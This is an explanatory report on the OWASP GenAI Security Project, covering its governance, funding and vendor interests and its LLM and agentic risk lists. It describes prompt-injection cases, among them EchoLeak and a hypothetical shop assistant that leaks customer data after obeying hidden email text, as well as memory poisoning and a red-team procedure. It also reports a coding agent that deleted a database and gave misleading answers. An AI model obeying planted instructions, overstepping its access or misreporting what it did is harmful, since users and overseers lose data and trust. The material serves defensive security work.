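The problems with the incident record support this caution. If OWASP had ranked by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped off the list, possibly because of how companies report attacks or how a classifier labels them. Developers might then have paid less attention to a risk that nobody knows how to eliminate. The web Top 10, which has far better data, still reserves two of its ten spots for risks that practitioners choose.

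Caution makes the ranking less accurate where the practitioners are wrong. Invicti thinks misinformation is probably still ranked too low, even after its rise. Next year's vote may not correct this, since practitioners who see it ranked seventh have little reason to move it up.

OWASP's reasons support giving incidents a small weight, but they don't establish that it should be exactly 25%. In the invented example with scores, entry A leads at that weight but falls behind B once incidents count for more than about 27%. If places are averaged instead, A leads only when incidents count for less than about 18%. OWASP could calculate the real order at several weights and publish the results alongside each entry's scores. If the first three entries stayed the same at 10% and at 40%, the exact figure would hardly be worth arguing about.

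## Widening the work from one list to a security project

The volunteers wrote the LLM Top 10 mainly for people who build applications. Security executives have other questions, such as which AI tools employees may use and who is responsible if a tool leaks data. In early 2024 the group published the LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist for these executives and for compliance officers. Steve Wilson explained in a later video from the OWASP GenAI Security Project why the work had to reach people other than developers.

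In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Updates on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications Project V2* (2024), posted on 19 April, Wilson wrote that the checklist's popularity had led the group to broaden its charter. The group would now produce resources for several audiences and cover generative AI in general as well as language models. The volunteers took this on in the middle of their first full revision of the list.

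The wider charter let the project cover subjects that didn't belong on the list, such as what a company should do when a caller uses a deepfake of its chief executive's voice. In September 2024, according to OWASP's history of the project, the threat intelligence initiative released a guide to preparing for and responding to deepfakes. In October the project added a guide to setting up an AI security programme and the first edition of a catalogue of security products.

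Scott Clinton told IT Brew that the project preferred to publish early and revise quickly in new areas, because company boards want AI immediately and won't wait for someone to work out how to secure it.

### A new name and flagship status

By early 2025, the group that wrote the "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications" still had the same name as the document, although it published much more than that list. Someone looking for advice on testing AI systems had little reason to look for it under the name of a top ten list.

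The group changed its name while it was being considered for flagship status, which OWASP gives to a few of its most important projects. In a public email thread, *Flagship status for two AI projects*, Springett (2025), vice chair of OWASP's Global Board, asked the foundation's project committee on 25 February to review the LLM project and the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate guide to AI security. OWASP then rated the LLM project as a "lab" project and the AI Exchange as an "incubator", one level lower.

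Starr Brown, the foundation's director of projects, replied that the core team was about to rename the LLM project and would use joint branding for a year so that it wouldn't lose recognition. Clinton said the new name was a response to "the committee's previous feedback". The Top 10 would become one of several initiatives and remain a distinct publication. He added that the project's new guides on red teaming and agents had each drawn more initial views than the list.

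Björn Kimminich reported the committee's response on 27 February. He welcomed the new name, which the committee had proposed earlier to make it clearer that the project covered several efforts. But the committee would not endorse either project for flagship status. It considered this a decision for the board alone, because there might be "strategic or political factors" it knew nothing about.

Springett pointed out that the committee's own charter required it to evaluate such requests and send the board a recommendation. He suggested changing the charter and promised to put the promotion to the board himself.

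OWASP announced the new name and status on 27 March, and attributed the name to the list's popularity and the project's wider focus. Andrew van der Stock said that the board's vote on such promotions came "after a thorough evaluation". The board probably did any such evaluation itself, since the committee had just declined to do one. Nobody in the thread opposed the promotion, so the unclear rule did no harm, but a rejected project could reasonably have asked who had judged it and on what grounds.

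### What the initiatives publish

The table covers the eight initiatives listed on the project's website in October 2026. Most of the examples come from that site and the project's *Initiatives* page.

| Initiative | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM and GenAI | The main risks in LLM applications | The 2025 and 2026 lists |
| Agentic security | Systems in which a model acts through tools | The Agentic Top 10; FinBot, a practice application |
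| AI bill of materials | What an AI system is made of | AIBOM Generator, an open-source tool |
| AI data security | Protecting the data that AI systems use | *GenAI Data Security Best Practices*, version 2, with new parts in November 2026 |
| AI security governance | Adopting AI safely across an organisation | The 2024 checklist; Threat Defense COMPASS |
| AI security solutions | Available security tools | *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, updated quarterly |
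| AI threat intelligence and response | How attackers use AI | The deepfake guide; *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (October 2026) |
| AI red teaming | Attacking AI systems to find weaknesses | A first guide in January 2025; the manual of October 2026 |

Some of these go beyond written advice. A bill of materials lists the parts of a product, which for an AI system include its models and datasets. If researchers discover that somebody has poisoned a dataset, a company with such a list can quickly check which of its systems depend on that dataset. FinBot simulates a financial services application for people to attack, much as Juice Shop lets them exploit ordinary web flaws.

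COMPASS is closer to the original checklist. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* page, it brings together threats, vulnerabilities and defences.

The red teaming manual has a more detailed procedure than a list of risks can offer. The OWASP GenAI Security Project divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Suppose a company wants to test an assistant that answers its employees' technical questions. The testers might proceed like this:

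1. They agree with the company on what they may attack.
2. They find out which model and tools the assistant uses.
3. They list every place where outside text can reach the model.
4. They try to plant instructions in one of those places.
5. They start a new conversation to see whether the instructions still have an effect.
6. They work out what an attacker could gain.
7. They write down the steps so that somebody else can repeat the attack.
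8. They help the company fix the problem.

An assistant with a memory might fail the fifth step, which is easy to overlook because a chatbot that forgets each conversation would pass it automatically.

The project also added the donated Agent Control Standard to its website in September 2026.

### From excessive agency to the Agentic Top 10

The volunteers covered agents in the 2025 LLM list by expanding the entry on excessive agency. Less than a month after publishing that list, they started a separate initiative. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Announcing the OWASP LLM and Gen AI Security Project Initiative* (2024) described systems that plan, use tools and reflect on their work, and promised research into how to secure them.

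Someone else had already begun a list. Ecosyste.ms' *Agentic-AI-Top10-Vulnerability* records a code repository that an account called "precize" created on 15 November 2024, with the stated purpose of creating an OWASP Top 10 for agentic AI. The repository's last recorded change was on 6 December, nine days before OWASP's announcement.

The official initiative first published a broader guide, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. A month later, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Top 10 LLM Applications Newsletter* (2025) introduced a companion, the Agentic Threats Navigator, which sorts threats by the part of the system they affect: reasoning, memory, tools, identity, human oversight or communication between agents. Starting with a broad guide avoided a problem from 2023, when the volunteers had to choose ten risks before anyone had properly surveyed the field.

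That summer the initiative began reducing the guide to ten entries. OWASP presented the first public draft on a video call, with local gatherings in London, Las Vegas, Athens and Tel Aviv. 184 people registered for the call. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a January 2026 presentation, lists some of the organisations that took part in the public consultation, including Airbus, JPMorgan, Microsoft and the US standards agency NIST.

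A board of 11 specialists also reviewed the list for OWASP. Two worked at the Alan Turing Institute in London and two on Microsoft's AI red team, and others came from NIST, Cisco, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Chris Hughes, who in 2023 had questioned whether overreliance was a security vulnerability, was one of the reviewers. The board gave the list more scrutiny than the first LLM list had received in its eight weeks of drafting, but having a reviewer from NIST did not mean that NIST had approved the list.

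The press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) reports over 100 contributors, while the leaders' launch post refers to hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. Neither mentions a ballot or a count of incidents, so readers can't tell from them why one risk ranks above another.

OWASP published the list on its website on 9 December 2025. Its ten entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent pursues the attacker's objective instead of its own.
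2. Tool misuse and exploitation: an agent uses a tool it is allowed to use in a harmful way, for instance by deleting valid records when someone asks it to clear out old ones.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: an agent acts with credentials or permissions that it picked up from a user or another agent and shouldn't have.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: an agent loads a tool, model or other component that somebody has tampered with or impersonated.
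5. Unexpected code execution: a crafted prompt or poisoned input leads an agent to write or run unsafe code.
6. Memory and context poisoning: an attacker plants false information in what an agent stores or looks up, and the agent relies on it in later tasks.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: agents accept messages without checking who sent them, so an attacker can forge, alter or repeat them.
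8. Cascading failures: one error or attack spreads through connected agents and does more damage at each step.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: an attacker takes advantage of people's trust in an agent's confident output to get them to approve something harmful.
10. Rogue agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and behaves like a malicious insider.

OWASP wrote that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks", but its launch post names a real case for only six of them. For the first entry, it cites EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. For rogue agents, it cites a coding agent, made by the company Replit, that deleted a production database. The post names no case for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced trust.

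These four may still be serious, and waiting for a disaster before warning people would defeat the purpose of the list. Sotiropoulos illustrates cascading failures with an agent that mistakes normal network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept its alert and shut systems down, causing an outage without any attacker. The scenario is plausible but weaker evidence than EchoLeak.

The last entry also brings back the idea of "inadequate AI alignment", which the volunteers dropped from Wilson's first draft. An agent that deletes a database and then gives misleading answers about it is a more practical problem than a misaligned chatbot, and the developer can at least restrict the agent's access and monitor what it does.

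The volunteers had some trouble settling the names. The first entry was "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release and "Agent Goal Hijack" in the launch post, and both versions appeared in Sotiropoulos's slides a month later. The sixth entry's name also varied, with "injection" on some slides and "poisoning" on others.

### A model as a component or as an actor

The project kept both lists because it distinguishes two ways of using a model. In the simpler one, a program sends the model text and decides what to do with the answer. In the other, the model chooses the next step itself and carries it out with tools. Rock Lambros said in the project's press release that security for language models concerned "single model interactions", while security for agents concerns models that can "plan, persist, and delegate". Wilson promised in the same release that the LLM list would remain a core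 resource with regular updates.

In practice there is no sharp boundary. Sotiropoulos shows a scale that starts with consumer chatbots and moves through company chatbots with access to documents, single agents, and teams of agents, ending with agents that work with outside agents over the internet. Seven of the ten entries on the agentic list also closely resemble entries on the LLM list. For example, goal hijack is largely prompt injection, and tool misuse is close to excessive agency. Only communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents lack an obvious counterpart.

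The technical assistant from the red teaming example is a borderline case. Suppose an employee describes a problem, the program searches the company's manuals, and the model either drafts an answer or requests a password reset. Ordinary code runs these steps in a fixed order, and the assistant keeps no memory of the conversation after it ends.

Although the model can trigger an action, it is better to treat it as a component than as an agent, because it makes one choice between two options and the program controls everything else. The LLM Top 10 covers most of what could go wrong. Its entry on prompt injection covers a request with hidden instructions, and its entry on excessive agency covers an assistant that can reset anybody's password. The agentic list's entry on identity is still worth reading, because if the reset runs under an administrator's account, an intern might be able to change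 the chief executive's password.

Now suppose the company lets the model plan its own steps, keep notes on earlier requests and ask a second agent to order replacement laptops. An attacker could plant a note that the finance department is exempt from identity checks, and the assistant might act on it weeks later. A forged message to the second agent could send laptops to a stranger. Because the model now acts on its own, the company also needs the entries on memory and communication between agents. It would not have needed them if it had only put a more capable model into the original design.

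A team can therefore check each feature separately without first agreeing on whether its product counts as an agent. Memory needs different precautions from tools that the system discovers while running. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises the list's principle as "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only as much autonomy as it needs for a safe, limited task. For the technical assistant, this would mean keeping the fixed sequence unless the company has a good reason to let the model plan.

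Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reported that the initiative's governance paper, due on 1 June, would match the list's controls to levels of risk, from simple assistants to complex manufacturing systems. The initiative was also launching an Agentic Research Council to connect academic work with the needs of people who defend systems.

Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that groups of agents can act too fast for a person to approve each step, so people should supervise the whole system and let software check individual steps. This differs a little from Wilson's advice to keep human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A company can follow both if such actions are rare, but if they are common, it will have to slow the agents down.

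### The cost of growing

Separate publications let the project cover agents fully without extending the LLM list beyond ten entries, but they also divide the same volunteers' time. In late 2024, *OWASP Expands Efforts to Secure AI Applications* reported a plan to update the LLM list twice a year from 2025. The next edition appeared in August 2026, more than 20 months after the previous one.

Growth was probably not the only cause, since the volunteers also had to collect and classify thousands of incident reports. But some of the same people, including Lambros and Ron Del Rosario, worked on both lists.

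More publications also need more maintenance. In late October 2026, the menu on the OWASP GenAI Security Project's website still listed the 2025 and 2023/24 editions of the LLM list but not the August edition, so anyone who used it would have found an outdated ranking. Fixing a menu takes a few minutes, so probably nobody had the job of checking it.

The expansion also makes more work for readers. A developer building an agent can now consult two top-ten lists, a threat guide, a development guide and a guide to MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools. Each has a purpose, but a small team may not have time to read them all, and the two lists partly describe the same risks under different names.

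### The AI Exchange and OWASP's other AI projects

The GenAI Security Project also overlaps with OWASP's other flagship project on AI security, the AI Exchange. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, founded the Exchange in October 2022, seven months before OWASP approved Wilson's list. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, it began as the AI Security and Privacy Guide, took its present name a year later and received flagship status in March 2025 along with the GenAI Security Project.

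The Exchange covers every type of AI, including older systems that classify images or predict numbers. It is a single guide that more than 170 authors update continuously, and it was 384 pages long by late 2026.

The OWASP AI Exchange stands out mainly for its influence on formal standards, which national and international standards bodies approve. It reports contributing 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to a European draft that supports the EU's AI Act. Van der Veer works on both standards and is a co-editor on the European side. Van der Veer (2025) argued to the Global Board in *OWASP's role in standardization* that involving OWASP's practitioners would keep standards practical and fair, and not "made in an ivory tower".

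OWASP also has several specialised AI projects. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) contains requirements that a tester can check, as the ASVS does for ordinary applications. OpenCRE links related requirements in different standards. OWASP has separate top ten lists for machine learning and MCP.

#### The case for fewer projects

Anyone looking for OWASP's advice on AI security first has to understand this arrangement. The OWASP AI Exchange considers fragmentation one of the main problems in the field and contrasts its own "coherent resource" with disconnected ones. That reads as a criticism of the GenAI Security Project, which the same page describes as "a growing collection of documents".

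The page also seems to misdescribe another project's list, the LLM Top 10. It warns that the list is intentionally incomplete and "does not include the security of prompts", but the 2025 edition had an entry on leaked system prompts. The phrase may refer to something narrower, such as protecting what users type, but a newcomer would have no way of knowing.

The two flagships also do some of the same work. In 2026 the Exchange had its own workstreams on agents and red teaming, and the GenAI Security Project already had initiatives on both. Both projects need qualified volunteers, and few people can test a group of interacting agents.

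#### The case for keeping them separate

The same text could not serve all the projects well, because a list of ten has to be short and a verification standard has to be exact. A formal standard also takes years to approve, whereas the volunteers added plugins to the first LLM list within months of the product's release. If every publication needed agreement from all of OWASP's AI projects, the fastest ones would probably be delayed the most.

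Their licences differ for practical reasons too. The Exchange gives up its copyright, so a standards body can use its text without conditions. The GenAI Security Project's share-alike licence requires adaptations to be shared under the same terms, which is awkward for organisations that sell their standards. A merged project would have to choose one approach or ask its contributors for extra permission.

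The OWASP AI Exchange sensibly recommends its own guide for securing a system, the LLM Top 10 for quick awareness and AISVS for an audit. This division works if people know about it. OWASP could put these three recommendations at the top of every AI project's website without merging any of the projects.

#### An attempt at coordination

In 2026 van der Veer helped set up Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC), a group that aims to agree on definitions and align existing guidance. CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) describes a "confusing mix of frameworks" that often conflict. It lists eight charter members, including two separate entries from OWASP, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project.

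That at least commits both to the same discussions. The SANS Institute, another member, quoted van der Veer as saying that the job was "not to build another framework" but to connect existing ones. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, an email to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) described the best outcome as a platform through which many organisations would speak with "one voice". He thought even the worst outcome, a map of existing initiatives and a few issues to settle, such as terminology, would be worth having. He asked the board to approve the new project quickly, before any of the other organisations set up an alternative.

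Common terms would help most where the projects already overlap. The two flagship projects could keep separate guides on agents and still agree on what "goal hijack" means, how it differs from prompt injection and which guide a developer should read first.

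## Paying for the work and handling vendor interests

The project's lists, guides and tools depend mostly on people OWASP doesn't pay. OWASP's *Donors and Project Sponsors* distinguishes "supporters", companies that lend staff, time or other resources, from sponsors, which give money. By November 2024 the project had more than 110 supporting companies and its first 11 sponsors.

Nobody has published how many hours volunteers and their employers contribute. If 100 people each spent 30 hours on a new edition, at $100 an hour to their employers, the labour would cost $300,000, more than the foundation spent on all its projects in 2025.

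Sponsorship pays for things that are hard to get from volunteers. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Become A Sponsor* page lists its uses as operations, outreach and education, along with specific projects such as data gathering and red teaming research. The OWASP Foundation also provides some operational support, which the project describes as limited.

### The 2023 dispute over funding

OWASP's projects were already short of money before Steve Wilson wrote the first draft of the LLM list. In February 2023, project leaders sent the foundation an open letter with five demands. According to OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023), they thought their projects alone needed $5 million to $10 million a year for developers, community managers and support staff. They also wanted companies, governments and major sponsors to have more say in running the foundation, and believed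 it could remain independent of vendors.

Two of the signatories, OWASP founder Mark Curphey and Glenn ten Cate, were on the board that received the letter. OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors* now requires directors to sign an agreement to disclose conflicts of interest, but the letter was about money and control of the foundation. Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?* (2023) reported only $5,368 of income for flagship projects. Andrew van der Stock replied for the foundation that it had spent twice as much on projects as on chapters in 2022, but the article said his reply gave little detail.

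Curphey resigned at a board meeting the next month after asking each member what had to change, according to OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference* (2023). In August, ten Cate wrote in the email thread *Vote of no confidence* (2023) that ZAP, a free tool for finding flaws in web applications, had left OWASP. He complained that the board still had no answer on projects and funding.

The LLM volunteers started work during this dispute. Their sponsorship programme, announced with the 2025 list on 19 November 2024, let them raise money themselves instead of waiting for the foundation to find it.

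### What sponsors pay and what they get

The programme began with three levels, one of them for companies that already supported the whole foundation. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Sponsorship Comittment* page now offers two, with these annual prices:

| Company | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 employees | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| Up to 1,000 employees | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup with less than $30 million in venture funding | $22,500 | $7,500 |

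A large company therefore pays more for Gold than for the foundation's own Platinum level, which OWASP's *Partnership Opportunities* lists at $25,000. In return, sponsors get their logos on the project's website and in every publication, discounts on sponsoring events, and joint webinars with the project. If a larger company buys a sponsor, it has 60 days to pay the difference in price, which could be $10,000 for a small Gold sponsor.

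There have been many occasions to apply this rule. In March 2026, OWASP reported that three inaugural sponsors had been bought: Pangea by CrowdStrike, Lakera by Check Point, and Prompt Security by SentinelOne. Two other former sponsors had also been bought, SPLX by Zscaler and Calypso AI by F5. OWASP presented these sales as evidence of its frameworks' "foundational role" in the AI security market. The evidence is weak, since large security companies had their own reasons to buy AI products, but OWASP's use of it shows how closely the project associates its success with its sponsors' success.

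The number of sponsors is harder to establish than the prices. The OWASP GenAI Security Project first announced 11 sponsors, then nine more in April 2025 (*OWASP Gen AI Security Project Announces Nine New Sponsors*, 2025), eight in March 2026 and four in September 2026. Both 2026 announcements list F5 as a new sponsor, so the four announcements cover at most 31 companies. Some may have left since, and others may have joined at other times.

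A conference biography, CyberRisk Alliance's *Scott Clinton*, credits the project with 140 sponsors. That figure probably includes supporters that only lend staff.

### Income and control of the money

OWASP doesn't publish the project's income separately. Its *Management Report (with Dashboard)* (2025) lists donations to all OWASP projects as $235,169 in 2024 and $500,720 in 2025. The 2025 figure is a tenth of the lowest amount in the 2023 letter. More than two-fifths of it arrived in December, so a few large payments to any of the projects could explain much of the rise.

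Project donations continued to rise in 2026. OWASP's *Management Report (with Dashboard)* (2026) shows $266,020 from January to May, compared with $121,291 in the same months of 2025. At list prices, the GenAI project's four September sponsors would add between $60,000 and $100,000 a year.

The same accounts list $157,523 in project expenses for those five months, including $95,173 for summits, $32,868 for services such as design, technical writing and translation, and $12,766 for travel. These figures cover every OWASP project.

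OWASP invoices the sponsors. The GenAI project's board approves the project's budgets, while the foundation's Global Board sets the overall budget and the limits on who can approve payments. In OWASP's *March 2026 Videoconference* (2026), the Global Board voted three to two to let the executive director approve payments of up to $25,000 alone, up from $10,000. Larger payments also need approval from the treasurer or the chair. OWASP's *Financial and Spending Authority*, which still gives the old limit, requires a Global Board vote for payments of $250,000 or more.

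It is less clear what happens to money the project doesn't spend. OWASP deducts 10% from restricted donations for administration and releases any unspent balance for general use after a year, but its donation form doesn't specify whether these terms apply to project sponsorships. OWASP's *Balance Sheet* (2026) shows zero restricted net assets at the end of 2025, so it doesn't show how much the GenAI project had left.

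In March 2026, the Global Board discussed separate profit and loss accounts for projects because the GenAI project and SAMM, which measures how well organisations build secure software, were raising and spending more. Publishing those accounts would answer most of these questions. For now, outsiders have unaudited monthly reports and the foundation's tax returns. As of July 2026, OWASP's *Finance & governance* page had no audited statements for 2022 to 2026.

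### Which leaders work for vendors

A sponsor's employees can help write a list, though the logos and webinars that come with sponsorship don't give the company control over it. The table compares several leaders' employers with the sponsors announced in November 2024, March 2026 and September 2026. Roles and employers are as of December 2026, except Golan's, which are from 2024.

| Leader | Role in the project | Employer | Employer announced as a sponsor? |
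|---|---|---|---|
| Itamar Golan | Core team for the 2025 list | Prompt Security, as chief executive | Yes, November 2024 |
| Steve Wilson | Co-chair and founder of the LLM Top 10 | Exabeam | No |
| Rock Lambros | Co-lead of the LLM Top 10 | Zenity | Unclear |
| Dmitry Raidman | Co-lead on AI bills of materials | Cybeats | No |
| John Sotiropoulos | Board member and co-lead on agents | Deep Cyber, his own company | No |
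| Ron Del Rosario | Co-lead on agents | SAP | No |
| Jason Ross | Co-lead on red teaming | Salesforce | No |
| Scott Clinton | Co-chair | Not given | Impossible to check |

A "no" doesn't prove that the company never paid, because sponsors also joined at other times. It is unclear whether Zenity was a sponsor, because the OWASP GenAI Security Project quoted the company's co-founder in September 2026 under a heading that covered both sponsors and supporters.

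Golan is the clearest case. He was on the core team that revised the list, and his company, which sells protection for AI systems, became a sponsor on the day the new edition came out. A reader would have had to compare two announcements to notice the connection, though nothing suggests that he pushed for a particular entry.

Volunteers who work for vendors can have a commercial interest in the project even if their employers don't sponsor it. Raidman co-leads the project's work on listing the parts of AI systems, and his company works on software supply chain security. He also used his expertise to help create the AIBOM Generator, which anyone can use for free.

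Other employees of sponsors also contribute. Straiker's chief architect, Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa, described himself as an active contributor when the company became a sponsor in March 2026. Fujitsu reported contributing to OWASP guidelines and using the project's work to develop its own scanning products.

### The product directory

The conflict of interest is most direct in the *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, the project's catalogue of security products. In September 2026 the project expanded it into an interactive directory with separate views for generative AI security, agents and red teaming. The project has also published criteria for choosing a red teaming vendor. A company can use the project's work to decide which risks matter, find products that address them and judge the vendors, and some of those vendors help pay for that work.

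A directory is useful to buyers in a market with so many new companies, and the project doesn't list a place in it among its sponsorship benefits. Its fairness depends on who chooses the entries and what interests they have. On the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Leadership & Contributors* page, Clinton's biography lists his work on the landscape and "multiple board and advisory roles with technology companies", but doesn't name the companies. They may have nothing to do with AI security, but naming them would let readers check whether any appear in the directory.

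The OWASP GenAI Security Project's website also carries sponsors' marketing. Its *Sponsors and Supporters* page, for example, advertises "99% detection accuracy" for Straiker's product. Buyers can't judge this number without knowing which attacks the company tested. Even if the product stopped 99% of all attacks, someone who tried 100 independent variations would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The project advises assuming that some attacks will succeed, but a reader could easily forget this after seeing the 99% figure under an OWASP logo.

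### Whether vendors have skewed the lists

A company that sells prompt filters benefits when a list ranks prompt injection first and recommends filtering. Its employees can honestly favour that result because they work every day on the problem their product addresses. No company has a sales team promoting advice that needs no product, such as removing a permission or not giving a model a tool.

Vendors use the finished lists. PromptArmor, an inaugural sponsor, sells assessments of other companies' AI products organised around the ten LLM entries. It therefore has an interest in what the entries are, though it could rewrite its sales page for almost any ten. When the 2025 list came out, Snyk connected its sponsorship with securing AI-generated code, a subject with no entry of its own. Snyk seems more likely to have fitted its marketing to the list than to have got the list it wanted.

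Excessive agency, which rose to third place in 2026, may be the entry most open to suspicion of vendor influence. Zenity sells security for agents, and its employee Lambros now co-leads the list. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury responded that the ranking "tells enterprises where to start". But Lambros may not have been in charge during the ranking, because the initiative's page still named other leads in July 2026. The entry also did well in both the vote and the incident record. Because OWASP hasn't published the votes, outsiders can't check how much support came from people who sell agent security.

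Some decisions went against vendors' interests. In 2023 the volunteers dropped their recommendation to filter malicious prompts, and developers can follow their main advice on excessive agency without buying anything.

No critic seems to have traced an entry or a recommendation to a particular vendor. In the most detailed critique of the 2025 edition, rharang objected that several technical measures don't fit the risks they are meant to address. One was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. It can hide a user's questions from whoever runs the model, but it doesn't stop a user from extracting confidential data through ordinary questions. rharang also doubted that anomaly detection could find malicious training data at scale.

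It's easy to imagine a vendor selling anomaly detection, but homomorphic encryption is harder to sell because it isn't very practical yet. rharang didn't blame vendors for either recommendation. Volunteers adding every technique they had heard of would explain both at least as well as vendor influence would.

#### Why the project needs vendors

Excluding vendors' staff would remove some of the best evidence. A company that screens prompts for many customers sees attacks that any one customer would see only in part, and many of those attacks never reach a public database. PromptArmor said it contributed "novel threat intelligence" to the project. But other volunteers may have to take private evidence on trust, especially if the company can't identify its customers.

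Competition between vendors gives some protection against biased advice. A company that sells prompt filters and one that sells access controls would prefer different advice, and either can object to a draft that favours the other. But vendors share an interest in making AI security look like a separate problem that needs new products. Companies that would have to buy those products have more reason to ask whether existing controls are enough. Several of the project's leaders work for such companies, including AbbVie and UnitedHealth Group.

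Open drafts let outsiders join these arguments, and the free licence stops any company from owning the result. If a vendor took control of the list, its critics could copy the text, correct it and publish their own version. But they couldn't use the OWASP name, and auditors and buyers take notice of the list because of that name.

### What the rules can prevent

OWASP has a conflict of interest policy, but it deals mainly with money. *Conflict of Interest* (2024) applies to every participant, and its summary tells them to declare conflicts and step away from related decisions. The detailed procedure covers only the foundation's directors, principal officers and employees, and members of committees with powers delegated by the board. The policy defines a financial interest as a stake in, or pay from, an organisation that has a deal with OWASP or is negotiating one.

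The conflict-of-interest rules work well if a director's company wants to sell software to OWASP. The director must disclose the interest and leave the room, and the other directors look for a better offer. The rules work less well for a list of risks. Suppose a volunteer who leads an entry on poisoned data works for a company that sells a scanner to detect it. If the company doesn't sponsor OWASP, the volunteer has no financial interest under the rules' definition, even though the entry could increase the scanner's sales. If it does, the detailed duties still apply only if the volunteer holds one of the listed positions, and it is unclear whether the GenAI project's core team counts as a committee with delegated powers.

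OWASP promises to name contributors in the work they help produce, which discourages anonymous lobbying. But it doesn't require them to disclose employers, shares or advisory roles, and it has no rule on when a leader should sit out a vote. The project states on its sponsorship page that sponsorship "does not impact project governance", but it has few rules to back this up. The rules don't prevent a sponsor's employee from gaining a binding vote by leading an initiative.

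The GenAI project at least avoids selling influence directly, offering sponsors publicity instead. At OWASP SAMM's highest sponsorship level, a company pays for core team members' time and gets a "significant say" in what they work on, according to *Enhance Your Brand's Commitment to Security by Sponsoring SAMM*. The OWASP AI Exchange lists taking part in developing guidelines and standards as a sponsorship benefit, although anyone can apply to become an author.

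Every initiative must also have a version that needs no funding, so a sponsor can't stop work on an awkward subject by refusing to pay for it. Sponsors can still pay for bigger versions of the initiatives they like. A group with no budget depends even more on members whose employers give them time, so the rule may increase employers' influence.

Undated minutes from an old OWASP meeting describe another safeguard, which required project leaders to accept sponsorship either from everyone or from no one. The GenAI project's rules don't include this safeguard.

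Strict recusal would be difficult because so many of the experts work for vendors, and some entries might lose everyone qualified to write them. Disclosure is easier, since the project could print each entry lead's employer beside the entry, note whether the company is a sponsor, and do the same for the people who maintain the directory. It could also ask voters whether they sell AI security products and publish the two groups' rankings separately. If the two groups ranked the risks in much the same order, there would be much less reason to suspect bias.

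## Using the categories as a shared vocabulary

A shared name for a risk lets people in different jobs work on the same problem. A tester writes "prompt injection" in a report, a developer looks up OWASP's advice on it, and a purchasing manager asks the next supplier how its product handles it. The names work less well when one attack fits several entries, or when two people are using different editions of the list.

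### One email, three labels

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. The assistant can look up any order in the shop's database and send email to any address. A stranger writes to ask about a sofa and adds white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice. The hidden text tells the assistant to find the last 200 orders and email the customers' names and addresses to another account, and the assistant does it.

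Three entries in the 2026 edition describe this incident, and each suggests a different fix.

| Entry | What it explains | Fix it suggests | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (LLM01:2026) | How the stranger took control | Remove hidden text, mark emails as untrusted and screen them for instructions | The next attacker words the instruction differently |
| Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) | Why the assistant could do so much damage | Let it look up only the sender's own orders and reply only to the sender | It can still give that customer a false answer |
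| Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02:2026) | What the shop lost | Check everything that leaves the assistant for personal data, including what it passes to its tools | It can still send spam from the shop's address |

Excessive agency is the best main label. One way to decide is to ask which single change would have prevented the loss even if everything else had failed. Screening might have caught this email but not a reworded one, and an attacker could get past a check for addresses by asking for them in code. If the assistant had been unable to open other people's orders, the hidden text would have achieved very little. Respan reports that OWASP defines excessive agency as the weakness that allows damaging actions, whatever made the model misbehave. OWASP wants ordinary code outside the model to check each sensitive request when it runs.

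The other two labels still belong in the report. The security team can see from "prompt injection" that it should search the inbox for similar emails, and the privacy officer can see from "sensitive information disclosure" that 200 customers may need a letter.

The main label would be different if the developer had pasted real customers' details into the assistant's instructions as examples and the assistant had quoted one in a routine reply. With no attacker and no misused tool, the right label would be sensitive information disclosure, and the fix would be to remove the details from the instructions.

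### From design review to purchase

For a design review, Respan recommends going through all ten entries and naming the feature that makes each risk possible. At the furniture shop, incoming email makes prompt injection possible, and the order lookup makes excessive agency possible. Anyone can write to the shop as often as they like, so unbounded consumption applies too. Vector and embedding weaknesses seem not to apply, because nobody has mentioned a search by meaning. If the team can't name a feature for an entry, either the risk is irrelevant or the team has forgotten something, such as an archive of old emails that the assistant searches for similar complaints.

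The exercise helps because the list covers much more than the model. chipkkang9, in *[AISec] OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, says the list treats an LLM application as a real software system, with a retrieval layer, plugins and user identities as well as prompts.

Testers can use the same ten entries to plan their work, but different risks require different access. Someone who can only write to the assistant can test hidden instructions, but needs to see where the model and its data came from to check whether an attacker altered the model before the shop downloaded it. Respan, which sells automated testing, advises sorting the tests by access at the start and reporting untested categories as untested, so that nobody assumes they passed. This is good advice whoever runs the tests. Respan also warns that a "resistance rate", the share of attacks a system withstood, describes only one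 run with one scope and one budget.

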